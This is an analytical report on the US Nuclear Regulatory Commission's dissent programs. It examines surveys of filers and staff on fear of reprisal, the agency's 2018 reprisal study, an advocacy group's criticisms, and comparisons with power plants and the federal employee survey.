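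According to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent*, 75% of survey participants said they received poor performance reviews after objecting. The agency released the survey assessment on the evening after Senator Edward Markey cited it at a hearing. Markey said his staff had heard from a growing number of NRC whistleblowers who felt that the agency systematically retaliated against them. In response, an agency spokesman pointed to the head of the risk analysis division, who had objected to a staff paper on renewing reactor licenses and still had his management job.

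The assessment of the DPO program, which NRC summarized later that year, was much more cheerful. Twelve filers still worked at the agency, and nine of them answered the survey:

- All nine said that management had heard their views.
- Eight said that the agency had understood them and treated them fairly. Eight also rated the panel as knowledgeable, independent, impartial, timely and thorough.
- Seven said that the process had improved the final decision, that the agency had fully considered their views, and that their managers had been supportive.
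- Six said they had received an award.

Nine replies from twelve people is a small sample but a good response rate. Even if the three who did not reply had all felt ignored, three-quarters of the group would still have felt heard. A bigger problem is that the survey did not reach filers who had left. The agency had closed 25 DPO cases by then, so if each had a different filer, about half of the filers were gone. Some had probably just retired, given what the 2000 audit heard about older filers. But the survey would also have missed anyone who left because of a hostile workplace, as the former employee in that audit said he did.

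The two programs may also treat people differently. As the 2010 auditors described the non-concurrence process, the manager responsible for the draft answered the objection, and the official due to sign the document decided what to do about it. Filers were therefore challenging people they worked with every day, often close to a deadline. DPO cases went to an independent panel and a more senior decision-maker. This could help explain why DPO filers were happier, though the surveys were not designed to test it.

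### How many people were behind the 75%?

Neither Government Executive nor the agency's blog post gave the number of people who took the non-concurrence survey. We can narrow it down from the percentages, because each must correspond to a whole number of people.

| What filers reported | Published share | Out of 8 | Out of 16 | Out of 24 | Out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor performance reviews | 75% | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
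| Exclusion from work activities | 63% | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Managers passing them over for promotion | 25% | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Verbal abuse by supervisors or colleagues | 25% | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Full consideration of their views | 32% | No fit | No fit | No fit | No fit |

If fewer than 50 people answered, the number of respondents must have been a multiple of eight to give 75%, 63% and 25% after rounding. No multiple of eight below 50 gives 32%, so a different number of people must have answered the question about full consideration. At least 19 must have answered it, since that is the smallest group that can give 32%.

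There are two possible explanations for this. Nearly everyone may have answered both questions, with a few people skipping one. For example, 24 people might have answered about consequences and 25 about consideration. In that case, at least 18 filers reported poor reviews. Alternatively, the percentage for the consequences question may be based on far fewer people. The question was a list on which filers could tick everything that applied, and the agency did not ask a plain yes-or-no question about negative consequences until its next survey. Filers who had suffered nothing may have ticked nothing and been left out of the calculation. The 75% could then be as few as six people out of 19 or more.

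The agency's other documents suggest that the larger base is correct. Its 2018 reprisal study describes the figures as shares of the filers who responded, and the matching DPO survey seems to have used all nine respondents. The 2010 audit supports the smaller base, because auditors who looked at the appraisals found only three lower scores among the filers known by then. But ratings may have worsened after 2010, and filers may have counted an unchanged rating as lower if they thought it should have risen. The headline figure cannot be interpreted safely without its base, and it describes people who had filed, not NRC employees in general.

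*NRC and the Non-Concurrence Process* (2014), a post on the blog Nuke Power Talk, dismissed the survey on other grounds, arguing that the sample was very small and that unhappy people are the most likely to reply to such surveys. The author knew of no case of discrimination against employees who had raised safety concerns, but thought that a manager might, consciously or not, be harder on a dissenter at appraisal time, and that a filer who felt rejected might see every later interaction in a bad light. Either could produce the survey results, and the survey data can't be used to distinguish them.

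### The redacted surveys

The Office of Enforcement surveyed filers again, this time those whose cases had closed from 2014 through 2016. It included both rounds of results in the study of reprisal it circulated inside the agency in January 2018. The survey listed 11 possible consequences for filers to tick. Some, such as a poor appraisal or a new assignment, could come only from managers, while others, such as the "cold shoulder", came from colleagues.

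The version of the study that NRC released in June 2018 has most of the filer results blacked out, and the rest are vague. Many filers in the two programs believed they had suffered negative consequences. Fewer non-concurrence filers reported damage to their appraisals in the 2016 survey than in the 2013 one. The study could not establish why response rates had fallen in both programs, but suggested that dissatisfaction with management's response to earlier surveys might be a reason.

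David Lochbaum, a nuclear safety specialist at the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, had requested the study under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency told him it had withheld the figures to protect the filers' anonymity, but he had obtained an unredacted copy of the page on DPO filers from a confidential source. Lochbaum (2018) published the page in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, argued that it identified nobody, and said his group had appealed the redactions.

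The agency's case for withholding the response rate was weak for the 2013 survey. Percentages such as 11% and 22% already imply nine respondents, since one in nine is 11% and two in nine is 22%. Nobody could work out from this which of the twelve people surveyed had complained. The agency had also announced in 2014 that nine of twelve DPO filers had replied, so in 2018 it was withholding a response rate that it had already published.

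The agency's privacy argument was stronger for the 2016 survey, where every figure on the page was either 0% or 100%. If every filer in a small group replied and all gave the same answer, anyone who knew the filers' names would know what each had said. DPO filers can choose to have their case files made public, so some names are easy to find. Lochbaum used those public files to argue that outsiders could already estimate how many people the agency had surveyed. That is true, but the files also make the privacy risk more plausible.

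All of the 2016 respondents said they had experienced a negative consequence, but Lochbaum acknowledged that "all" may have been one person. A single respondent can only produce figures of 0% and 100%. Two or more would have had to give identical answers to all 11 items on a list, which is possible but less likely with each extra person. The text the agency left visible, "DPO submitters responded", suggests more than one, although the hidden words could be "one of the". Lochbaum also said that more than one DPO filer had told him privately that they reported negative consequences in the survey, but he did not say in which year.

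The rise from 22% or less on each item in 2013 to 100% on some items in 2016 is therefore not evidence of a trend. The 2013 results are more useful because they can be compared with the 2014 assessment. The nine people who all said that management had heard them are almost certainly the same nine of whom one or two reported particular consequences, such as reassignment, exclusion from work or a damaged appraisal. An agency can give dissenters a fair hearing while their own branch treats them badly.

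Lochbaum thought the study as a whole proved that the NRC had a chilled work environment. He relied on surveys of all staff and on the agency's own definitions, which depend on employees' perceptions rather than proven reprisal. The study found that its data did not conclusively show either pervasive reprisal or a chilled environment. Lochbaum is right if the definitions are read literally, but then almost any large employer would have a chilled work environment, because two worried employees would be enough.

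### Five reports in three years

For its 2018 study, the Office of Enforcement also tried to count how many employees had formally complained of reprisal for raising a concern or differing view. It asked the inspector general, the human resources office, the agency's lawyers, the civil rights office and the staff union. From their answers, "it appears that five reports of reprisal may have occurred" in the previous three years.

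The wording is cautious because the office had asked for numbers, not names, so one complaint that passed from the inspector general to human resources could have been counted twice. Other complaints could be missing because the employee went to an outside agency or because the complaint was part of an age or sex discrimination case. The office could not learn what the five complaints were about or how they ended. It also did not establish how many came from people who had used a dissent program. Employees can also suffer reprisal for speaking up in a meeting, so some of the complaints may not involve a dissent program.

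Five reports is a small number, given that many filers said in surveys that filing had hurt them. Most of their complaints may have been mistaken or about slights too small to report, or employees may have thought that reporting was not worth it. The study leaned towards the second explanation but acknowledged that it had no hard data. Employees might expect disbelief, inaction or further retaliation. Their own managers might handle the grievance, and the inspector general could decline to investigate and refer it back to those managers.

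The NRC also had no procedure for handling complaints of retaliation. Its directives on dissent forbade reprisal but gave nobody the authority to investigate it. In December 2014 the staff sent the chairman a plan that included setting up such a procedure by June 30, 2015. More than two years after that date, the study listed the lack of one as a problem.

Complaints were more common where a procedure existed. The agency received an average of 19 formal discrimination complaints a year from its staff between fiscal years 2014 and 2016, and about 30 harassment complaints a year under its anti-harassment policy, which covers characteristics such as race, sex and age. The five reprisal reports in three years amount to fewer than two a year. This gap makes the low count of reports weak evidence that reprisal was rare. It does not prove that staff were hiding reprisal, because anyone can be harassed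 but only staff who speak up can suffer reprisal for it.

Suggestions for management included asking all employees whether they had experienced reprisal and, if they had not reported it, why not. Another was a panel to review proposed personnel actions that showed signs of retaliation. For example, if a supervisor wanted to lower an employee's communication rating because the employee's non-concurrence was badly written, the panel would ask whether the employee's other writing had also declined. If it had not, the panel might advise against the lower rating. This would have helped with the cases the auditors could not resolve in 2010, because somebody would have examined the manager's reasons before the rating was final. Several members of the working group thought the panel was unnecessary.

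### The 2018 improvement project

While people outside the agency argued over the reprisal study, the Office of Enforcement reviewed how the two programs worked. Harrison and colleagues interviewed senior managers, filers, panel members and outsiders, including nuclear power companies and the Union of Concerned Scientists. Filers in both programs mostly worried about effectiveness, such as whether reviews were independent and led to the right decision. The officials who decided the cases mostly worried about efficiency, especially the staff hours each case took. Harrison called this difference the biggest challenge of the project, because the programs had to become more effective while using less time.

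Most of the people interviewed agreed that the agency would keep the programs even if no dissent ever changed a decision, because it valued giving staff a formal way to speak and be answered. Travers had said something similar in 2000. Most interviewees also agreed that the project should not make it harder to file, so any savings would have to come from handling cases differently after filing.

Harrison made 20 recommendations. Several were mainly about saving time:

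- The deciding official could settle a DPO without a panel if it repeated an old issue, contained no new information and had already had a thorough review.
- A panel could have fewer than three members if they had enough expertise and independence.
- Office directors and regional administrators could delegate cases to their deputies.
- Filers would have to rate the urgency, safety significance and complexity of their issue as high, medium or low.

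Other proposals were closer to what filers wanted. A team of respected experts would assess each DPO at the start, and the agency would post the status of follow-up actions on an internal web page. To sign a document before the review of a non-concurrence was complete, an official would have to coordinate with the director of the Office of Enforcement. Harrison expected the most from an ombudsman or someone with similar skills, who would try to settle conflicts early and meet the filer after each case. Reports in 2010 and 2012 had already recommended an ombudsman.

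Filers had most reason to dislike the proposed change that would settle repeat issues without a panel. It would save the most work on weak cases, but it would also let an official who was losing patience decide that an issue was a repeat. Harrison's safeguard was that the filer could still appeal.

The project did little about retaliation directly. Its charter excluded "issues related to employee behaviors and leadership models", which covers much of what filers had complained about since 2000. Harrison treated bad experiences as a reason people might not file, and hoped an ombudsman and better training in handling conflict would prevent such experiences. But none of the 20 recommendations involved checking what happened to filers' ratings or assignments afterwards.

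### What changed after 2018

Harrison's recommendations still needed approval when he wrote them up, but some resemble rules that the agency later adopted. For example, the 2023 directive on DPOs lets deputies decide cases and allows "rapid resolution" without a panel. NRC also revised the non-concurrence directive, citing feedback from participants, staff surveys and the reprisal study among its reasons. In 2010 the official who signed the document decided the outcome, but the 2020 version gives that decision to someone more senior. This gives the filer a more independent judge, although it is unclear whether the change came from Harrison's project or an earlier revision.

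The agency has also set a more realistic time goal. It now aims to decide a DPO within 135 business days, or about 190 calendar days. That is almost four times the old 49-day guideline for DPVs, but close to the 200 days that auditors found in 2000 after excluding the two slowest cases. A target that staff can meet is better for filers than one that nearly every office misses. But a dissent about an operating reactor could still take most of a year if the filer appeals.

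In October 2025 the Nuclear Innovation Alliance recommended that the NRC improve internal communication during the DPO process and "continue to scale" its responses to the safety significance of the issue. The word "continue" suggests that the agency had already moved towards the graded approach that Harrison proposed. Filers would probably welcome better communication, since only 5 of the 27 interviewed in 2000 said anyone had told them about delays.

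The senators who asked in September 2026 for recent non-concurrences may learn what staff objected to and how managers answered. The forms will not show what happened to the filers' ratings, assignments or promotions in the year after they filed. Finding that out would require repeating the 2010 appraisal check and comparing filers with colleagues who had not filed.

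## How many nuclear regulatory staff trust the programs?

About 62% of the NRC employees who answered the inspector general's 2015 survey said they would use the DPO program in appropriate circumstances. Only 31% agreed that using it would not hurt a career, and about half did not know. Staff became much more comfortable speaking up in general between 1998 and 2009, but the improvement then stopped. In the 2020 survey, which seems to be the newest one public, scores fell in every category that could be compared with an earlier survey.

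### The surveys from 1994 to 2015

Well before the NRC began regular surveys, its reviews of the DPO program in 1987, 1989 and 1994 all found that employees feared reprisal and saw a stigma in filing, according to a 2000 audit by the NRC Office of the Inspector General. For the 1994 review, the agency surveyed all employees on whether the climate for using the DPO process was favorable. About 25% said it was, 40% said it was not and 33% had no opinion. According to the NRC's 2018 reprisal study, respondents wrote that filing was "suicidal to your career" and that a filer would look like a troublemaker.

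Since 1998, the inspector general has hired a consulting firm, now called Willis Towers Watson, to survey all permanent staff every few years. The surveys are voluntary and have provisions for anonymity, according to NRC (2010). Staff can agree with a statement, tend to agree, tend to disagree, disagree, or choose a question mark if they don't know or have no opinion. The consultants add the first two answers together and call them "favorable". If agreeing with a statement would be unfavorable, they add the two disagreeing answers instead.

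The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2020) lists how many people took part in each round.

| Survey | Staff invited | Surveys completed | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 3,013 | 1,696 | 56% |
| 2002 | 2,868 | 1,525 | 53% |
| 2005 | 3,206 | 2,269 | 71% |
| 2009 | 3,935 | 3,404 | 87% |
| 2012 | 3,755 | 2,981 | 79% |
| 2015 | 3,670 | 2,561 | 70% |
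| 2020 | 2,802 | 2,132 | 76% |

The 2012 row uses 2,981 completed surveys, which is the figure in the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *2012 NRC Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2013) and fits the 79% response rate. The 2015 and 2020 reports both misprint it as 3,981, which is more than the number of people invited.

Agreement rose on the two survey statements with the longest trends. In 1998, 45% of respondents agreed that "Most of the time it is safe to speak up in the NRC", compared with 77% in 2015. In 2002, 37% agreed that employees could take the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal, compared with 64% in 2015. NRC's reprisal study found no significant change on either statement after 2009.

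Hiring may explain part of the rise. The number of staff invited to the survey grew by 37% between 2002 and 2009, as the agency expanded to license the wave of new reactors the industry expected. In 2015, employees with less than a year's service were among the most positive groups, and those with five to 15 years were the least positive. If the same was true earlier, the many newcomers in 2009 would have raised the average even if existing staff had not changed their minds.

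Neither statement mentions a dissent program. An employee may feel safe objecting in a meeting and still think that filing a formal dissent would be a serious mistake.

### Willingness and expected harm

The share of staff who had heard of the programs rose from 82% in 2005 to 91% in 2012, according to Lochbaum's *Chillin' at the NRC* (2015). But confidence in the DPO program fell between 2009 and 2015 on every measure in the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *2015 NRC Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2016). That report gives the 2015 figures and the change since each earlier survey, so we can calculate the earlier figures to within about a point.

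| Statement about the DPO program | Agreed in 2009 | Agreed in 2012 | Agreed in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I would be willing to use it in appropriate circumstances | 70% | 69% | 62% |
| It is effective, from what I know or have heard | 53% | 51% | 47% |
| Senior management supports it | 62% | 59% | 49% |
| It functions properly | 41% | 43% | 37% |
| It has no negative effect on career development | 37% | 36% | 31% |

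Staff belief in senior management's support fell the most, by 13 points in six years. In 2015, the questions about dissent programs had a combined favorable score of 47%, the lowest of the survey's 16 categories and the only one below 50%.

In 2015, 62% of respondents were willing to use the DPO program, but only 31% were confident that using it did not harm careers. At least half of those willing to file therefore either expected harm or were unsure. Some of them may have thought that a serious enough safety problem would justify the risk, as many of the filers auditors interviewed in 2000 did.

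About 16% said they would not be willing to use the DPO program, and 13% would not use non-concurrence. Around 22% were unsure about using the DPO program. Someone who has never had a serious disagreement with the agency may not know what they would do.

Much of what staff believe about the program must be hearsay, because the agency receives only two or three differing professional opinions a year. In 2015, 20% of respondents, about 500 people, had heard within the past year of someone whose supervisor reacted badly to a differing view. Many of them could have heard about the same well-known case.

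The staff most likely to need the programs seem to have rated them more highly. Among the offices that report to the agency's top career official, only the two that dealt with operating and new reactors scored significantly above average on the dissent questions. Administrative and security staff often chose the question mark, meaning "don't know", and the consultants suggested that these groups may not use the DPO program at all.

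Staff in the focus groups that helped the consultants design the 2015 survey were more pessimistic than those who answered the survey. Most participants thought the agency had set up non-concurrence only to document disagreements, and feared that disagreeing with a manager would probably affect their advancement. The consultants heard from a small fraction of the workforce in nine focus groups and 26 interviews, and one person's bad experience can sway a group discussion. But people may also describe a fear in conversation that they would mark as "don't know" on a form.

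### How many staff expected filing to hurt a career?

NRC's reprisal study reported that about a third of employees believed the two programs have a negative effect on career development, and that about half didn't know. The study reversed the meaning of the first figure. In the inspector general's survey, 31% agreed that the program "has no negative effect on career development".

We can estimate how many expected harm by subtraction, using the charts in the study's appendix. They show that 51% of respondents chose the question mark for the DPO program in 2015:

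- 100% − 31% who agreed − 51% who didn't know = 18% who expected harm

The same calculation gives 18% for 2012 and 16% for 2009. *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (Lochbaum, 2017), a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, gives the same figures for those years and 22% for 2005.

From 2009 to 2015, the share of staff who expected harm from filing stayed between 16% and 18%. The share who thought filing was safe fell by six points, and the share who didn't know rose by four. Staff had mostly become less sure, which is a milder problem than growing fear. The agency could possibly have reduced this uncertainty by publishing what happened to past filers.

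### The 15% who would not file

The Union of Concerned Scientists' web page *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (2017) makes a similar but larger mistake. It says surveys showed that "only 15 percent" of NRC staff would be willing to raise a safety concern through the DPO program. In fact, about 15% were unwilling, while 70% were willing in 2009 and 69% in 2012.

Lochbaum's report, published with the page, makes the same error for 2009 and 2012, giving the percentage of staff who would not use the program as the percentage who would. He had the figures right in his 2015 blog post, where he wrote that a steady 15% would not use it.

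The mistake is easy to make because survey reports reduce each question to a favorable and an unfavorable percentage, and readers have to check the question's wording to see what each one means. It is also fairly easy to catch. If only 15% were willing, the other 85% must have been unwilling or unsure, and checking how they divided would have shown that 69% fell into a group the report doesn't mention.

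A less obvious problem is that some writers count people who don't know as if they had disagreed. Lochbaum reported that in 2012, 39% of the workforce did not believe they could tell their supervisor the truth without fear of reprisal. That figure is everyone except the 61% who agreed with a statement about taking the truth up the chain of command, so it includes those who chose the question mark. The statement was also about the chain of command in general, not the employee's own supervisor.

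Both inversions made the NRC look worse than its survey results did, and one of them was the agency's own.

### The staff who did not answer

The response rate fell from 87% in 2009 to 79% in 2012 and 70% in 2015. This matters if the people who stopped answering felt differently from those who continued. They may have been disillusioned, as the agency's reprisal study suggested. In 2015, only 37% of respondents thought the agency had taken significant action after the previous survey. Timing may also have contributed, because the 2012 survey ran in September, while the 2015 survey ran from November 23 to December 31, over Thanksgiving and Christmas.

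Suppose that the share of non-respondents willing to use the DPO program was always 20 points lower than the share of respondents. The true figure for all staff would then be lower than the published one by 20 points times the proportion who did not answer:

| Survey | Published share willing to use the DPO program | Share who did not answer | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 70% | 13% | 67% |
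| 2012 | 69% | 21% | 65% |
| 2015 | 62% | 30% | 56% |

Under this assumption, the eight-point fall becomes an 11-point fall, and the flat results on speaking up after 2009 become a decline of about three points. Falling response rates therefore probably made the trend look slightly better than it was, but not by enough to change the overall picture.

In 2015, 62% of the staff who took the survey were willing to file, down from 70%. The staff who skipped it could account for the whole decline only if nearly nine in ten of them would have been willing to file.

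The rise before 2009 is harder to check because barely half the staff answered the first two surveys. In theory, non-response could have created the appearance of a rise. If everyone who skipped the 1998 survey felt safe speaking up, the true figure that year was 69%, and if nobody who skipped the 2015 survey did, the true figure then was 54%. But there is no good reason to think that non-respondents differed so completely between the two years. If the share who felt safe was 20 points lower among non-respondents than among respondents in both years, the increase would be slightly larger than the published one.

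None of these surveys reached people who had already left. According to NRC's reprisal study, 7% of the departing employees who answered an exit survey between January 2014 and March 2017 said that fear of reprisal had influenced their decision to leave.

### The 2020 survey and what has changed since

The response rate recovered to 76% in the next survey, in February 2020. All 12 categories with a 2015 figure had declined, nine of them significantly, and the consultants called it the largest drop between any two of their seven surveys. A falling response rate can't explain the decline, because a larger share of staff took part than in 2015.

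The dissent programs were among the areas that declined least, though fewer than half of the answers about them were favorable. Staff lost more confidence in management, and the share who believed that its decisions were consistent with the agency's mission fell 13 points in five years. The NRC Office of the Inspector General also reported that, among the questions on safety, some of the largest falls since 2012 were in two beliefs that matter greatly to potential filers. These were that the NRC's culture is conducive to raising safety and quality concerns and that managers properly resolve the safety issues staff report.

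Some of the agency's leaders told the consultants beforehand that fear of reprisal was a concern of past years. They thought tighter schedules were now more likely to cause disagreements, because staff might differ over the risk to safety. Participants in the regional offices said people needed formal processes less where they trusted local managers. But employees who weren't supervisors were significantly less positive about the dissent programs than the agency average, so the leaders may have been too optimistic. The NRC's resident inspectors, who work full time at the power plants, were more positive than their colleagues in 12 of 16 categories in 2015 but less positive in 10 of 13 in 2020.

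The consultants also used a regression to see which attitudes best predicted staff's views on safety. Opinions of the dissent programs were the second-best predictor, after opinions of management. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the same people answered both sets of questions on the same form, and someone who is fed up with the agency will probably rate it poorly on everything.

The agency has changed a great deal since that survey. In May 2025 President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear energy, one of which directs the NRC to streamline licensing and revise its regulations, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's list of challenges for fiscal year 2026. The following month, former commissioners, senior leaders and staff met to discuss the agency's culture and spent part of one of their four sessions on the DPO and concurrence processes, according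 to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025). No published survey seems to show whether staff trust the programs more or less under the new orders, and the available percentages describe the workforce of early 2020 or earlier.

### Would the commission accept these results from a power plant?

Lochbaum argues that the NRC demands better of the companies it regulates than of itself. His main example is the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that leaking coolant had corroded away nearly six inches of the reactor vessel's steel head, leaving about a quarter of an inch. The owner had replaced the head by late 2003, but the NRC kept the reactor shut until spring 2004 because the plant's safety culture had not recovered enough.

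The owner also surveyed its workers, and 70% said they felt free to raise concerns with management. Lochbaum compared this with the 69% of NRC staff who were willing to use the dissent programs, but the questions differ, since someone may be willing to talk to a manager but not to file a formal dissent. On a more comparable question in 2015, 68% of NRC staff agreed that they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation, which is close to the owner's result.

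His 2017 report adds other plants where smaller groups of workers expressed fear.

| Plant | What workers reported | What the NRC did |
|---|---|---|
| Millstone, Connecticut | 11% knew of co-workers who would not take concerns to the plant's employee concerns program (1997) | Fined the owner and ordered it to hire an independent firm to oversee that program |
| Davis-Besse, Ohio | 7% could not raise concerns without fear of retaliation (2003) | Allowed a restart on condition that outsiders assessed the safety culture every year for at least five years |
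| Salem and Hope Creek, New Jersey | 6% could not use the employee concerns program without fear of retaliation (2003) | Wrote to the owner and held follow-up meetings on its remedies |
| San Onofre, California | Nearly 25% of those interviewed thought management would retaliate against people who went to the NRC (2010) | Wrote to the owner and met it twice about a 33-step plan |

The 18% of NRC staff who expected a DPO to damage a career looks serious compared with these, as does the 13% who told the 2015 federal employee survey that they could not report a suspected violation without fear of reprisal. But the wording of the question matters a lot. At Davis-Besse, 7% said they couldn't raise concerns without fear, while 21% disagreed that management refused to tolerate retaliation. The NRC looks worse than the plant when compared with the first figure and better when compared with the second.

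A more basic weakness of the comparison is that these percentages didn't prompt the NRC to step in, and the agency does not seem to have a survey score at which it acts. It issued its Millstone order in 1996, the year before the survey in the table. It was already holding Davis-Besse shut when workers there took their survey, and it opened its review of Salem and Hope Creek because the owner kept running reactors with safety equipment known to be broken. At San Onofre, it was responding to a sharp increase in complaints from workers.

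Lochbaum could answer that the NRC has had warning signs of its own. He points out that it tolerated unsafe refueling at Millstone until its inspector general intervened, and that it had considered Davis-Besse perhaps the safest plant in the country. He also wrote in 2018 that more NRC employees had contacted him than workers from all nuclear plants combined in every year but one since he joined the Union of Concerned Scientists in 1996. Many more people work at the plants, but they can take complaints to the NRC. NRC employees have no comparable regulator, so more of them may call an advocacy group.

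The commission's closest reply to Lochbaum's report is the 2018 reprisal study, which lists the report as a source but doesn't answer it point by point. The study concluded that its data did "not conclusively identify" pervasive reprisal or a chilled work environment. It also acknowledges that no all-staff survey had asked employees whether they had experienced reprisal, so the surveys could hardly have been conclusive either way.

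The charge of a double standard is most convincing in the case of the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania. In 2009, after workers' allegations had increased, the NRC warned the plant's owner about a potential chilled work environment without waiting for conclusive evidence. But in a warning letter the NRC only asks an owner to investigate and respond, and it did something similar internally. In June 2016 it adopted a plan to build "a greater climate of trust", which led to the reprisal study. The Union of Concerned Scientists was therefore wrong to claim in a 2017 blog post that the agency had taken no steps. According to the NRC, Congress later required a progress report on the tasks that the agency's top career official set in response to the study.

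The same blog post links the slow response to the gap between senior managers' survey answers and everyone else's. Its author recalled the survey consultant saying at a briefing that this gap was wider at the NRC than at any other organization it had surveyed. The 2015 results partly fit this, since senior and middle managers scored more than ten points above the agency average. But the consultants' written report calls the pattern common in government and private companies.

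Comparing remedies avoids most of the problems with the percentages. In 2004 the owner of the Salem and Hope Creek nuclear plants told the NRC that it had created a board of executives to review proposed discipline, promotions and transfers, so that nobody would be punished for raising a safety concern. The NRC's guidance to the industry includes a similar practice. The 2018 study used that practice as the model for a review panel it suggested for the NRC's own staff, though some of the working group thought the panel unnecessary.

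## How do agencies compare on the federal employee survey?

Until 2024, most federal agencies asked their staff the same question about fear of reprisal in the Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey (FEVS). In 2014, 2015 and 2017, 75% of the NRC staff who answered agreed that they could report lawbreaking without that fear. The question has little to do with formal dissent, though. When the NRC added its own question about raising "different opinions" in 2017, only 69% gave a favorable answer. Even when agencies used the same question, differences in response rates made them hard to compare. The government cancelled the survey in 2025 and ended it in 2026, leaving each agency to survey its own staff.

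### How the survey worked

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central human resources agency, ran the survey every two years from 2002 to 2010 and every year after that. According to *2024 Office of Personnel Management Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey Results*, the technical report on the last round, OPM emailed every eligible employee in the participating agencies, sent up to four reminders, and gave each agency's staff six weeks to answer. Most of those eligible were permanent employees. Political appointees and contractors could not take part.

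In 2024, 674,207 of 1,645,841 eligible employees (41%) completed the federal employee survey. That rate was normal for recent years. OPM reports response rates of 34% to 44% for 2020 to 2024, compared with 41% to 52% for 2010 to 2019.

OPM weighted the 2024 results because so many employees did not respond. It had invited every employee, so each respondent started with an equal weight. OPM then increased the weights in groups with lower response rates, so that if half of a group took part, each respondent counted for about two people. Finally, it adjusted the weights until the totals for sex, minority status and sub-agency matched the actual workforce. This corrects for differences that appear in personnel records, but not for fear. If frightened employees are less likely to respond than similar colleagues who are less afraid, the weighted results will still underrepresent them.

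For most questions, OPM reported the share of respondents who agreed or strongly agreed, leaving out anyone who chose "Do Not Know". The NRC inspector general's consultants kept such answers in their percentages, which lowers the share agreeing. In their 2015 survey, 31% of NRC staff agreed that filing a DPO does not harm careers, and 51% did not know. Without the 51%, the share agreeing would be 31 ÷ 49, or 63%. The FEVS also had a middle answer, "Neither Agree nor Disagree", which some of the 51% might have picked, so the equivalent FEVS score would fall between 31% and 63%.

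Agencies could add up to eight questions of their own, and 62 agencies did so in 2024.

### Who answered at each agency

Response rates varied so much that two agencies with the same score might have had workforces with quite different views. The last column of the table shows how much a score would overstate the true figure if, even after weighting, nonrespondents were 20 points less positive than respondents.

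| Agency | Surveys completed in 2024 | Response rate | Possible overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department | 11,037 | 78.3% | 4 points |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 2,006 | 73.4% | 5 points |
| State Department | 8,888 | 32.8% | 13 points |
| NASA | Not in the survey | None | None |
| All participating agencies | 674,207 | 41.0% | 12 points |

The 20-point gap is an assumption, but any gap in the same direction would produce the same ranking in the last column. A State Department score nine points above the Energy Department's could therefore result entirely from who chose to answer. OPM wrote that its sample was large enough to put government-wide percentages within one point of the true value, with 99% certainty. That margin covers chance error, which is tiny with 674,207 respondents, but not the effect of a million people who did not respond.

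The Energy Department has the highest response rate of the three, but the survey was open to only about a tenth of the people who may file a DPO there. The department's figures imply that about 14,100 employees were eligible for the survey, while about 109,000 people, mostly contractors, may file. Many of those left out work at the weapons and cleanup sites where the program matters most.

NASA has not taken part in recent years and runs its own survey instead.

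The table compares only participation. The scores below on opinions about reprisal cover the NRC alone, but researchers can calculate scores for other participating agencies from OPM's public data file, which masks some details to protect respondents.

### What the 75% measures

For the reprisal question, staff rate how far they agree with the statement "I can disclose a suspected violation of any law ...". The statement covers a minor breach of travel rules as well as a dangerous cover-up, and it does not specify whether the employee would go to a supervisor, the inspector general or Congress. It leaves out most of the disputes that dissent programs exist to handle, because those disputes involve no violation.

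The NRC's reprisal study includes both the standard question, about disclosing violations, and the agency's own, about raising different opinions. In 2017, 75% of respondents answered the first favorably and 69% the second. If roughly the same people answered both, at least 6% of them felt safe reporting a violation but not disagreeing. That would be around 170 to 220 people in a workforce the size of the NRC's at the time. The true number could be much higher, because anyone who felt safe disagreeing but not reporting a violation would have narrowed the gap.

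More people worry about disagreeing than about reporting a crime, possibly because the law protects professional disagreement less clearly. Another possible reason is that few employees ever encounter serious lawbreaking at work, so they answer that question in the abstract, while most have disagreed with a manager and remember how it went. A disagreement also involves the manager directly, whereas a violation may be someone else's and can be reported straight to the inspector general. The survey results do not show which of these reasons matters most.

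The 69% figure is more relevant but still does not cover formal programs. In 2015, 62% of staff told the inspector general that they would use the DPO program. The shares fall from reporting a violation to voicing an opinion to filing a formal dissent, but the years and the treatment of "don't know" answers differ, so the size of each drop is uncertain.

The standard question works better for comparing offices within one agency, where the method and the year are the same. POGO's *Whistleblower Reprisal Feared in Key Parts of DHS Watchdog* compares offices under the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, whose job includes protecting whistleblowers. In 2022, most respondents in three of these offices did not give a favorable answer, and the three scored worse than both the department and the government as a whole. Some of these groups may have been small, since POGO's cutoff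 was ten respondents. In a group of ten, one person's answer changes the score by ten points. Respondents who did not answer favorably also include those who chose the middle option, so the results do not show that most staff feared reprisal.

### Did fear rise every year at the NRC?

The Union of Concerned Scientists states on its web page about the NRC that the share of staff who could not disclose a suspected violation for fear of reprisal rose every year from 2010 to 2015, when it reached 13%.

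The 13% is believable, since 75% answered favorably that year and the remaining 12% neither agreed nor disagreed. But describing the 13% as unable to report goes a little further than the survey question does. Someone who disagrees with the statement may mean that they would report it but would be afraid.

The claim that the unfavorable share rose every year is harder to check, because the web page gives a figure only for 2015. Starting in 2010 seems fair, since the survey became annual that year. The favorable share was 75% in both 2014 and 2015, so any rise in the unfavorable share between those years must have come almost entirely from people who had been neutral, which would be a real but mild change. The favorable share was also 75% in 2017, which gives no sign that things got worse after the period the claim covers.

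If the unfavorable share did rise in all five intervals, chance is an unlikely explanation, because six numbers in random order would run from lowest to highest only once in 720 times. The total rise could still be small, since five increases of half a point add up to 2.5 points. The inspector general's surveys found little change over a similar period in the share of staff who expected filing to hurt a career. The claim of an annual rise is plausible but not reliable without the yearly percentages.

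### How the common survey ended

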